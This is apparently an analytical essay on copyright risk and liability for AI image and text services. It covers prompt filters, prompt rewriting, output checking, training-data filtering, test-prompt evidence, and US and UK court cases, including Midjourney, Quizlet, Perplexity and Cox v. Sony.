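A provider can block a prompt before it reaches the model, using a list of names or a program that classifies prompts. In a test by He and colleagues, a language model judged whether each of 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts resembled a copyrighted character. It caught 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary prompts. Most users presumably aren't asking for protected characters, though, so false alarms could outnumber correct blocks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred would produce a protected character. Out of 10,000 prompts, the detector would catch about 94 of those 100 and also block about 300 of the other 9,900. More than three-quarters of the blocked prompts would be harmless.

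Commercial services seem to rely heavily on names when deciding which prompts to refuse. In the Sony AI test, Runway's model and Amazon's two models refused about 80% of prompts that named their subject, and most of the named prompts that got through asked for logos. They refused descriptions far less often, and the average refusal rate for descriptions across all 14 models was 7–8%. The three strictest models refused 1–2% of logo prompts of any kind, which is a serious gap for anyone printing goods. The services returned a generic error code when they refused a prompt, so Hoag and colleagues could not tell which precaution had caused any refusal.

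Prompt rewriting uses a language model to replace the user's request with a more generic description before the image model starts, so the user still gets a picture, but a different one. When He et al. imitated the instructions that OpenAI used for DALL·E, the number of characters that Playground drew fell from about 30 to 14. It didn't fall further because a rewritten prompt could still describe the character. One replaced "Mario" with a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Adding a negative prompt, a list of things for the model to avoid, brought the number down to about 4, and the pictures matched the users' general requests as well as before. However, the system in that experiment was given the character to avoid, while a real service has to identify it from the prompt.

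*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) describes a simpler variant that instructs the model to be creative and not to infringe any copyright, and adds that a precaution must still give the user a relevant picture. DALL·E 3 refused only 11% of prompts yet produced recognisable results far less often than most models, so its low rate in the table may be due to rewriting. Confirming this would require running the model with rewriting switched off.

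Neither blocking nor rewriting prompts helps much when the prompt looks innocent. Nothing in "a silly mascot for a banana stall" mentions a Minion, so only a check on the finished picture can catch one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, tested seven vision-language models as checkers, using 200 images for each of five famous characters. Human annotators judged that some images showed the character. Others were near misses, made by steering a generator away from it. Claude 3.5 flagged every image that showed the character, but only 42% to 64% of its flags were correct, depending on the character. GPT-4o missed a few, and 37% to 71% of its flags were correct.

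The near misses made this a hard test, and more ordinary pictures would probably cause fewer false alarms. Newer models still make many errors, though. When Hoag and colleagues tested 14 of them on 14,809 labelled images to choose their own judge, the best was right 68% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "nothing protected". Some of the errors may come from the labels, because the annotators looked for one target per image while the models had to report any character, celebrity or logo.

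The last precaution is to take the works out of the training data. The best evidence on this concerns the grey Getty Images and iStock watermarks that early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced in their pictures. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) reports the evidence of each side's expert. Models memorise images that are repeated in their training data, and an earlier study had put the threshold for whole images at between 200 and 3,000 duplicates. Stable Diffusion 1.2 still produced watermarks, even though a filter had removed training images with an estimated watermark probability above 50%. In the later XL and 1.6 versions, 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce a watermark yielded none, though separate experiments found one watermarked image from XL and three from 1.6.

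That is a large reduction, but a studio could probably expect a smaller one for a character. Software can search for a watermark because it looks much the same every time, whereas the Minions appear in thousands of poses, on lunchboxes and in fan drawings, often under captions that don't mention them. If a filter missed enough of these images, the model could still learn what a Minion looks like.

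### Test prompts and real users

Copyright owners usually prove that a model can reproduce their work by trying it themselves. Disney and Universal's 2025 complaint against Midjourney included the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An image made this way is good evidence that the model can draw Chewbacca but poor evidence of how often it does, because the plaintiff picks both the prompts and the pictures that go into the complaint. If a model returned a protected character once in 500 ordinary requests, an investigator who made 5,000 requests could find ten such images and attach them all.

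In *Getty*, the judge, Joanna Smith, had to assess evidence from test prompts. Getty's expert had prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of Getty photographs, reworded captions, and invented prompts containing phrases such as "news photo". Stability's expert called the results a "proof of existence", and the experts on both sides agreed that the prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. Both parties accepted that the tests mattered only if real people might type such prompts. The witness who chose and wrote many of the prompts conceded that her only aim was to make watermarks appear.

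The judge found better evidence in a few online posts by members of the public. One user had asked for a "photo of two girls hugging" and another for a Japanese temple garden, and both complained about the Getty watermark on the results. From these and similar posts, she found that real users of versions 1 and 2.1 had received watermarks. None of the users was known to be in the UK, but she saw no reason for the model to behave differently there. She rejected the only such picture attributed to XL because it was made before the public release. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty could not show that real UK users of the later versions had generated any watermarks. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that the judge thought it "impossible" to know how many watermarks had appeared in real life, even for the early versions.

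US judges have asked for less evidence at the start of a case. In November 2025 Judge McMahon let news publishers proceed against the AI company Cohere on 75 examples obtained by their investigators, although Cohere objected that the investigators had broken its terms of service to get them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* accepts this at the pleading stage, when a plaintiff only has to make a plausible claim. It argues that the same examples should count for much less at trial if normal use doesn't produce infringing outputs.

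The number of attempts behind each example would help a court to judge this, but it can be hard to get. In June 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the studios suing Midjourney need not hand over test prompts they had left out of their complaints, because these revealed their lawyers' thinking. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) that the ruling makes it harder to examine how difficult the infringing pictures were to obtain. The court considered the unused tests trivial compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. Evidence from real users doesn't always favour the provider, because if subscribers often type "Chewbacca", the studios' test prompt is fairly typical.

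The parties have since agreed to sample those prompts, using a method described in ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026). For each character, Midjourney searches its records by keyword and hands over 385 generation jobs, chosen by a formula that the studios can check. The margin of error for a percentage is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the sample size. It is largest when p is one half, where it comes to five percentage points for n = 385. The records include flags showing how Midjourney's own systems classified the content, so they may also show what its filters detected.

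The sample can give a reasonable estimate of how many keyword matches depict the character, but the parties can still dispute whether those pictures infringe. It is also likely to miss the cases most like the seller's, because a search for "Minion" won't find a prompt such as "a silly mascot for a banana stall". The picture made from that prompt would be the best evidence that the model produces the character even when users don't ask for it.

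### What the seller can find out for herself

The seller has an advantage over a prompt filter because she can see the finished picture. If she has seen the films, she can probably recognise the character at a glance from the goggles and capsule-shaped body. She is much less likely to recognise a character from a game she has never played. In the Sony AI test, less-known subjects still turned up regularly, though better-known ones did so about 1.7 times as often. Even people who know a character can disagree about a borderline picture, as the researchers labelling images for He and colleagues sometimes did.

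A reverse image search, which finds pictures similar to an uploaded one, can fill some of the gap. Results full of Minions are a clear reason to drop the design. Finding only unrelated pictures is weaker evidence that the design is safe, because the model may have drawn the character in a new pose, or the original may be in a printed book or a game that the search engine has never indexed. Searching for a written description of the features might turn up a character that the picture search missed. No search can settle whether the resemblance is close enough to infringe.

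She could also use a vision-language model to check whether the picture shows any known character. Going by the tests on famous characters, a "no" is fairly reassuring for Batman but much less so for an obscure mascot, which the model may never have learned to recognise. A "yes" will often be a false alarm, but that matters less to her than to a provider handling millions of pictures, because she can look up the named character and compare the two herself.

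## Direct liability of AI services in US courts

By October 2026 no US court seems to have decided, after hearing evidence, whether a company that trains and runs its own image model makes the pictures its users ask for. The studios' case against Midjourney may produce the first such ruling. Judges have ruled on a study site for students and on text services, and the weight of each ruling depends partly on what stage the case had reached. If a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they could amount to infringement. Summary judgment usually comes after both sides have exchanged evidence, and it ends a claim without a trial when no reasonable jury could decide it the other way. A jury's verdict settles disputed facts, usually without giving reasons. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind judges in other cases,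 though it may persuade them.

### The vending machine and the instrument

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in the federal trial court for Los Angeles in June 2025, and the court later joined their case to a similar one from Warner Bros. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls the image service a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. A subscriber who types a short request for Darth Vader in some setting gets a picture of him to download. The studios mainly claim that Midjourney itself reproduces, displays, distributes and adapts their characters, both when it trains its models and in the outputs. If Midjourney argues that its subscribers are the volitional actors, meaning the ones who cause the copying, the studios want it held liable for the subscribers' infringement instead.

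The vending machine comparison works only if the characters come from Midjourney rather than the user, so the most useful examples in the complaint are prompts that don't name a character. The prompt "superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man. The studios also cite tests by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who got characters from *Toy Story* with "animated toys" and Minions with "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls". Marcus and Southen also got Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa with the single word "screencap".

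These prompts differ in how much they help the studios. The Minion prompt resembles the seller's, but it includes the goggles, so Midjourney can say that the user described the character. Someone who types "screencap" asks for a frame from some film, though the model determined which one. "Superhero fight scene" is the strongest example for the studios because the user requests only a type of scene that thousands of artists have drawn. The studios add that the pictures often contain costumes, accessories and backgrounds missing from the prompt.

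In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) describes its platform as "an instrument for user expression" that creates images only when users direct it, often after long experimentation. It repeatedly refers to images "created by Midjourney users". It denies infringement but disputes fewer of the underlying facts than one might expect.

| What the studios allege | What Midjourney answered |
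|---|---|
| Anyone can search the Explore page of its website for a character and find subscribers' pictures of it, along with the prompts behind them | Explore displays many users' images and is searchable, but does not advertise infringement |
| Midjourney curates the search results on Explore | Denied |
| The service blocks some prompts for violence and nudity, but has no such measure for the studios' characters | True, but the law does not require one |
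| Midjourney can control the prompts that subscribers submit | It has the right and ability to moderate them |
| It ignored both studios' letters of complaint | It received Disney's in December 2024 and Universal's just before the suit, and answered neither before the suit began |
| It selected the studios' works for training | It trained on billions of public images, of which only a small fraction may contain frames from the studios' films |

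Under the *Zillow* test, the studios must show control, selection or instigation by Midjourney. As evidence of control, the blocked prompts show mainly that Midjourney could also have blocked images of the Minions. The test concerns what Midjourney actually did, so its failure to build such a filter is a fairly weak reason to call it the maker of a copy. Its admission about moderating prompts fits the supervision condition of vicarious infringement better.

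Selection is harder to judge. The studios allege that Midjourney chose their works, but they also quote its founder, David Holz, as saying that it collects "all the images it can". His statement is useful evidence of copying in training, but it somewhat weakens the claim of selection because it suggests that Midjourney took images indiscriminately. The studios' allegation that Midjourney filtered and reformatted the images before training supports that claim better. If the filtering favoured film stills, or if staff sought them out, Midjourney would look more like Cablevision choosing individual titles for video on demand than Cablevision choosing which channels its customers could record.

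The Explore page involves the right of public display, so the studios may not need to win the argument about prompts to succeed on that claim. If Midjourney's staff choose what appears on the page, they are doing what made Zillow liable for the photographs its moderators selected. If subscribers' pictures reach the page automatically and a search engine sorts them, Midjourney has a decent defence. The studios allege curation only "on information and belief", meaning they expect the evidence to support it but do not yet have that evidence.

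Midjourney also argues that it can't know whether a picture infringes until the owner complains and explains how someone is using it, because a picture of Darth Vader might be private fan art or satire. It says the studios should have followed its notice procedure by listing the infringing images and the web addresses where they appear. This argument is not a defence to the direct claim, which doesn't require knowledge. It may help Midjourney dispute that any infringement was wilful, and it is relevant to the safe harbour, which Midjourney pleads as a separate defence.

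The notice procedure suits Midjourney's Explore page, where each picture has a web address to report. It does little about the generation of new pictures, because Midjourney's servers have already made a picture of a Minion by the time it has an address, and removing it does not stop the next subscriber from getting another. A court could therefore treat displaying a picture on Explore as storage for a user, but not treat generating it that way.

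A subscriber who uses Midjourney to make fan art of Darth Vader for a private joke may well have a fair use defence. But if Midjourney is the maker of the image, a court would also look at Midjourney's own purpose, which is to sell subscriptions. In the Michigan copy shop case, the judges gave weight to the shop's commercial purpose even though students wanted the readings for study.

Midjourney's account of its technology may also hurt it. The company says that a model learns much as people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns from many examples, and that it makes each new image from scratch without retrieving one from storage. This supports its argument that training is fair use. But it also makes the model seem less like a photocopier and more like a commissioned illustrator, who would be a direct infringer. That makes it harder to describe the service as an instrument.

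Midjourney answered the complaint instead of asking the judge to dismiss it, so the direct claim went ahead without a ruling on who makes the pictures. The judge in the MiniMax case allowed a similar claim to proceed, but based only on the facts the studios alleged. The Midjourney case is still in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a judge approved a plan on 29 September 2026 for Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. As of October, the court had not decided Midjourney's separate motion against the contributory claim, which is part of the studios' fallback if the direct claim fails.

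The data should include captions and other records attached to the images. These could show how many images of Minions Midjourney used in training and whether the captions named the characters, and might also show where Midjourney got the images. Such evidence bears on selection far more directly than any number of sample pictures.

### When the user supplies the work

The fullest ruling so far supports the tool argument and comes from the same trial court that has the Midjourney case. Barkley & Associates sells test-preparation materials to nursing students. Quizlet, a study platform with more than 60 million users, has AI tools that use OpenAI and Google language models to write study guides and practice tests. Barkley sued after finding its content on the platform and in the AI tools' output. On 14 July 2026 the court granted Quizlet summary judgment on all the claims, according to the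 law firm Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026).

Both sides agreed that students had uploaded Barkley's materials. The AI tools worked only after a student had selected or supplied something to study, and the court concluded that the student, not Quizlet, was the volitional actor. Barkley offered screenshots of AI-generated text, but that text came from users' prompts that referred to user-made flashcard sets. The court treated the AI as the user's tool even though the AI had composed the output.

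The court also rejected vicarious liability. Subscribers got more frequent use of the AI tools but no extra access to Barkley's material, so the court found that Quizlet had no direct financial interest in the infringement. It held that the safe harbour would have protected Quizlet anyway, because Quizlet had an effective takedown process and had removed 3,881 study sets after Barkley's notices. The safe harbour ruling may be less useful to other companies, because the court refused to consider some objections to the process that Barkley raised only at the final hearing.

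The *Quizlet* ruling deserves more weight than a refusal to dismiss because the court had seen the evidence, but that evidence concerned works that students had uploaded. If no student had uploaded Barkley's flashcards, Quizlet's tools would have had nothing of Barkley's to summarise, unless OpenAI or Google had happened to train on it. Midjourney could draw a Minion even if no subscriber had ever uploaded one, because its model had already learned the character. A seller's prompt therefore does not explain why protected details such as the Minion's goggles appear in an image, in the way that a student's upload explains why Barkley's material appeared in Quizlet's output.

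Providers will still quote the court's broader reasoning that the user remains the actor when an AI produces the output. Read literally, that reasoning would cover every image service and every prompt, including "a silly mascot for a banana stall". The court did not need to go that far to decide *Quizlet*, and a judge could accept the result but limit it to material that users supply. The ruling would then apply naturally to a subscriber who uploads a still from *Despicable Me* and asks for the same character in a Santa hat.

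Quizlet did not build or train the models it used, either. Many businesses could offer image generation the same way, by passing customers' prompts to another company's model. If the seller had used such a service, the business that took her prompt could argue that it had chosen neither the character nor the training data, and the company that built the model could argue that it had never dealt with her. *Quizlet* does not show how to divide responsibility between the two, because the students' uploads were enough to decide the case.

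Thompson Coburn compares the ruling with *Post University v. Learneo*, in which another study platform lost. Users uploaded syllabuses, assignments and exams to Learneo's Course Hero site. The jury heard that Course Hero removed Post University's copyright notices and other identifying information, added its own logos, watermarks and notices, and sold access to the documents. On 4 March 2026, after a nine-day trial in Connecticut, the jury awarded Post University $75,375,114.85.

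Almost all of that sum was for removing or falsifying copyright management information, such as titles, authors' names and copyright notices, which US law treats as a separate wrong when done with the necessary knowledge or intent. The jury found 3,015 violations and awarded the maximum of $25,000 for each. It awarded $114.85 for the infringement of five registered works, and rejected Course Hero's fair use and safe harbour defences for all five. The verdict form contains no reasons, though Thompson Coburn suggests that a file that a platform has rebranded and put behind a paywall is no longer merely stored for a user.

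The two cases do not fit neatly with Thompson Coburn's general lesson that a platform is liable when it becomes the actor instead of providing infrastructure. In one, a judge decided who had copied some study materials, while in *Learneo* a jury mostly punished false labelling. Course Hero's labels also did not raise the question of whether a machine had composed a protected work. *Learneo* is more useful as an example of where a user's responsibility can end. The students uploaded the documents, but nothing in Thompson Coburn's account suggests that they asked Course Hero to replace the university's name with its own. An image provider has a similar problem if its software adds a protected character the user never requested.

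### What the OpenAI ruling left open

Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling a group of copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft that began as ten lawsuits in several courts (Smith, *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*). On 27 October 2025 he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. This early ruling helps publishers and authors suing over chatbots, but less on direct liability than the headlines might suggest.

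The authors had submitted ChatGPT summaries of their books. Stein accepted that these left out much of the plot and character development, but he saw them as attempts to condense central protected elements, according to MLex's *OpenAI must face US copyright claims over ChatGPT, judge rules* (2025). His ruling was therefore about similarity, and it establishes that a plaintiff can plausibly allege infringement by an output that does not repeat the original word for word. That would matter to a studio whose character appears in a new pose.

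Judge Stein's ruling does not establish that OpenAI, rather than the person who asked for the summary, made the copy. Perplexity, an AI search company defending similar claims, told another New York judge that the argument about who made the copy, known as volition, "was not before Judge Stein". OpenAI can presumably still contest the point later, because the authors must prove every part of direct infringement at trial.

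Stein ruled on another motion in December 2025, in a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) dismissed two of the claims that OpenAI had challenged and part of another, and let the rest continue. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, reads the decision as confirming that claims over AI outputs can survive a motion to dismiss. The decision again addressed allegations and made no finding about who had made any particular output.

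### Perplexity's argument that the user did it

Perplexity has asked judges to decide the point directly. When a user asks a question, its "answer engine" searches the web, gives the pages it finds to a language model along with the question, and returns a written answer with links. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Unlike an image model working from training alone, the language model has the relevant pages as input, so it can repeat them closely.

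Britannica (2025), which sued together with the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, alleges that Perplexity infringes at three stages: when its software copies articles while crawling their websites, when it copies relevant articles again to feed them to the model, and when the model returns a close copy or summary. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity in December 2025 over both the inputs and the outputs, and the broadcaster CNN did the same in May 2026.

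Perplexity has moved to dismiss claims about its outputs. It first did so against Britannica in November 2025, arguing that the claim rested on "atypical usage", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). It made a similar motion against the newspapers, which then amended their complaints, and it tried again in April 2026. Its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) relies on *Cartoon Network* and applies the tool argument to Perplexity's own service. Perplexity argues that users make any infringing output because they start the process with a prompt and everything after that is automatic.

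The sample prompts in the newspapers' complaints help this argument because they were requests for the first five paragraphs of an article, for exact passages, or for the contents of a particular *Times* or *Tribune* story. Someone who types such a prompt has chosen the work almost as clearly as a Cablevision customer choosing a programme. Perplexity says the publishers or their lawyers probably wrote the prompts, and that this unusual behaviour was the proximate cause of the copies. It adds that the newspapers gave specific examples for only eleven works, although the *Tribune* alone had listed more than 3,200 copyright registrations.

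The argument weakens when the user doesn't ask for a particular article. One of Perplexity's own examples of an ordinary question is how many bedrooms the White House has. Perplexity's software, rather than the person asking, chooses which websites to consult and which sentences to use, and the company advertises that it gathers information from "top-tier sources". Cablevision's recorder never had to choose a programme for a customer who had named only a subject. The newspapers allege that close copies appear especially when users ask about things the newspapers have reported. If they can prove it, the comparison with the recorder will be much less convincing.

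Perplexity cites *EMI v. MP3tunes*, a 2016 Second Circuit decision, as an example of when automated systems can be directly liable. The online music service in that case retrieved copyrighted material that no user had specifically requested. Perplexity distinguishes itself on the ground that the publishers' prompts asked for specific articles. A studio could use the same distinction against an image service that returned a Minion to someone who had asked for a banana mascot.

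According to Moreno (2026), in *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs*, the two newspapers answered in May 2026 that Perplexity can't blame users for the output of a system it built with copied news. This argument, like Pager's similar view of training data, has to overcome Cablevision's win. The publishers would have a better reply if they stressed that Perplexity, unlike Cablevision, selects among sources and writes something new from them.

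Even if Perplexity won these motions, it would still have to defend itself against the claims about crawling and feeding articles to the model. It has not asked the judges to dismiss those claims, which it describes as concerning its own volitional acts. The output claims therefore give the publishers an additional route to liability. A studio suing an image provider also has a separate claim over training, but it has more to lose if its output claim fails, because the provider may persuade a court that training was fair use.

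The motions seem to have been undecided in late August 2026. On 21 August, Perplexity made the same argument against CNN before Judge Loretta Preska, who also has the newspapers' cases. Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026) quotes Preska's 2019 opinion in *Lopez v. Bonanza.com*, where she called the start of the copying the "pivotal factor", but its list of authorities includes no ruling on the earlier motions. Perplexity had already lost a ruling in a suit by the publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, but Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) shows that the judge there decided only whether the case belonged in her court.

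If Preska accepts the argument, she will have held that Perplexity does not make its outputs, even on the publishers' version of the facts. That would be a stronger ruling for providers than *Quizlet* in one respect, because no user uploaded the articles. But it would still interpret the law of the Second Circuit, where the button test has its firmest support. The judge in the Midjourney case must follow the Ninth Circuit, which treats volition as proximate cause. If Preska refuses to dismiss the claims, the publishers can try to prove how the system chose its sources, but they will not yet have shown that Perplexity made the copies.

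Perplexity had some success with a similar idea outside copyright in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the actor in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an appeal about access to Amazon's computer systems. A provider might cite the case to argue that software acts on behalf of the person using it. But computer-access law is largely about permission, and a shopper with an Amazon account has some permission that software might use on the shopper's behalf. The seller has no rights in the Minions, so she can't give the image service permission to use them.

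## When knowing about infringement makes a provider liable

If a court decides that the user makes the picture, the studio can still try to hold the provider responsible for what the user did. The studio also needs this kind of claim to hold the provider liable for the shirts, which the provider neither prints nor sells. US law offers two such claims, contributory and vicarious infringement. Until March 2026, a contributory claim depended largely on what the provider knew. Knowledge alone now does almost nothing to support a contributory claim, and vicarious liability never required it.

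Both claims fail unless some user has infringed. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed music publishers' secondary claims over song lyrics returned by Anthropic's chatbot Claude, because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. Later that year, according to Loeb & Loeb, the court accepted amended claims that Anthropic knowingly let Claude return the lyrics and benefited financially. A studio suing over a Minion shirt can show infringement more easily, because it can point to the seller's sales. But a subscriber's private fan art may be fair use, in which case the provider can't be secondarily liable for it.

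### The video recorder and the file-sharing programs

Universal and Disney's lawsuit against Sony over the Betamax, the first video recorder for home use, still shapes this area. The studios argued that people who taped broadcasts were infringing and that Sony had supplied the means. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices first voted five to four the other way, before Justice O'Connor reconsidered.

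The Court borrowed a rule from patent law. Selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and the Betamax had two. Some owners, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, didn't mind people taping their programmes. Taping a broadcast to watch it later was also fair use, even if the owner objected. Sony knew that some buyers would infringe, but it could not tell which ones and had no further involvement with them after the sale.

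An online service stays in contact with its users, and lower courts held it to a stricter standard. They relied on *Gershwin*, a 1971 Second Circuit decision, under which a person is liable who knows of infringing activity and induces, causes or "materially contributes" to it. Courts required fairly specific knowledge. Napster, which ran a central index of the music files on its users' computers, could be liable only for infringing files it had reasonable knowledge of and failed to act on. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit said the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available through the system and could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, but continued to provide access.

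Under that test, a letter from Universal would have put an image provider in a difficult position. The provider would have known about the Minions, and blocking the word "Minion" would have been a very simple measure. It could have answered that a letter about a character doesn't identify any particular infringing picture, and judges might well have disagreed on that point.

Grokster and StreamCast, two successors to Napster, gave away file-sharing software that worked without a central index, so they had no control over how people used it. The Ninth Circuit thought *Sony* protected the companies because the software had lawful uses. The Supreme Court reversed in 2005, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, "as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps", even if the product also has lawful uses.

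The Court inferred that aim from three kinds of evidence. Both companies had targeted former Napster users, who they knew wanted to infringe. Neither had tried to develop a filter. Both sold advertising, so their income grew as people used the software more. The Court added in a footnote that the lack of a filter would not have been enough without the other evidence, and AI companies now rely heavily on that footnote.

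### What *Cox* changed

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal sharing of their songs, and over roughly two years MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address linked to infringement. Under its policy, Cox warned and suspended subscribers and could terminate them after 13 notices. During that time it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for infringement of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept supplying connections to people it knew would infringe.

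All nine justices of the Supreme Court sided with Cox, and Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. He wrote that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that its service was tailored to infringement, meaning it had no substantial lawful use. Cox had neither induced its subscribers to infringe nor sold them such a service. Thomas also noted in Cox's favour that it "repeatedly discouraged" infringement, although it had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringing.

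Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that nothing in *Sony* or *Grokster* limits copyright owners to the majority's two routes. In *Grokster*, the Court had said that other fault-based rules from the common law could still apply. She would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted its subscribers, which requires an intent to help the wrong succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent when a defendant was substantially certain of the result and went ahead anyway. Cox was not liable under her test because a notice identified only an internet connection, and Cox could not tell which member of the household, or which neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, had used it.

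She also thought the majority had made the safe harbour for access providers pointless. In her example, a customer tells a shop that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy, and the majority's rule allows the shop to sell him one.

Sotomayor's test would put an image service at considerably greater risk of liability than it did Cox. A service with accounts can usually link each prompt and picture to a customer, so it couldn't rely on ignorance as Cox could. It still doesn't know what the customer will do with the picture. Someone who generates forty pictures of Minions might plan to sell them or use them at a child's birthday party. However, only two justices supported her approach.

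Legal scholars have split over the decision. In *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony*, an update to his copyright treatise, Goldstein (2026) calls it "ill-considered". Band (2026) reports in *Cox v. Sony* that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, argued that the majority ignored decades of lower-court precedent and that Congress might have to correct it. By contrast, *Getting Online Copyright Right* argues that the lower courts' theories never had a coherent basis. Ochoa's objection is probably the most relevant to AI. He argues that Thomas treated a service like a product. Sony, he says, had no contact with its buyers after the sale, but a service provider can learn that a particular user infringes and decide whether to keep serving that user.

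The table applies the old and new tests to an image provider. The entries are predictions because no court has decided a contributory claim against an image provider after hearing evidence.

| What the provider does | Knowledge plus material contribution | *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| Knows in general that some users make protected characters | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Receives a letter about the Minions and leaves the word "Minion" unblocked | Probably liable | Not liable on that ground alone |
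| Advertises with Minions that its own model drew | Liable | Probably liable |
| Offers a separate add-on that draws only Minions | Probably liable | Possibly liable |

### Advertising with other people's characters

MiniMax marketed its Hailuo service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios alleged that its advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram showed AI-generated versions of their superheroes, and that it paid Instagram users to demonstrate the service with those characters. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax also sponsored tutorials on making videos such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. In April 2026, Nanonoble, MiniMax's affiliate in Singapore, asked the judge to dismiss the contributory claim because of *Cox*. *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026) reports that it was one of the first AI companies to do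 so.

Judge Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the claim on 22 May. Loeb & Loeb reports that he considered the targeted advertising an affirmative step to induce infringement, which was enough to plead the claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* says he "had no trouble" reaching that result. The studios must still prove their allegations, but the legal reasoning looks sound and has a long history. In 1911 the Supreme Court held the Kalem Company liable for a silent film of *Ben Hur*. Kalem only sold the film to distributors, and theatres gave the infringing shows, but Kalem had advertised the film for that use. Thomas cites the case in *Cox* as an example of inducement.

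An inducement claim is strongest when the user names the character. Someone who sees Spider-Man in a provider's advertisement, subscribes and types "Spider-Man" has done what the advertisement encouraged. The seller who asked for a cheerful yellow creature was not responding to such an advertisement, and may not have meant to get a Minion at all. But naming the character also gives the provider its most plausible defense to direct infringement, which is that the user made the copy. A studio therefore has good reason to plead both direct and contributory infringement, because each covers prompts for which the other is weak.

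Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim in July 2026. It argued that a service isn't liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios don't allege it affirmatively encouraged anyone, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney also argued there is no evidence it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The studios replied that Midjourney misreads *Cox* and that the decision leaves room for claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney responded that the studios rely on conclusory allegations and on the conduct of third parties, according to MLex's *Midjourney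 replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Judge Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October, according to PayAuthors.

The missing-evidence argument is weak at this stage because the judge must take the studios' factual allegations as true. According to Brooklyn Law School, Warner alleges that Midjourney put Warner's characters in promotional materials, and that the Explore page markets the service and encourages subscribers to generate more. The law firm Sterne Kessler describes a similar allegation that Midjourney uses pictures of characters to attract new customers and persuade existing ones to upgrade.

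If Midjourney's own staff chose Batman for a promotion, the case looks much like MiniMax's, though without the paid tutorials. The Explore page is less clear because subscribers made those pictures, which is presumably what Midjourney means by third-party conduct. A gallery that shows whatever subscribers produce is weak evidence of a wish to promote infringement. The studios would have a stronger case with proof that Midjourney favoured characters when it arranged the page. The promotional allegations should probably survive the motion if the complaints give concrete examples. Winning the motion would not end the studios' direct claim against Midjourney.

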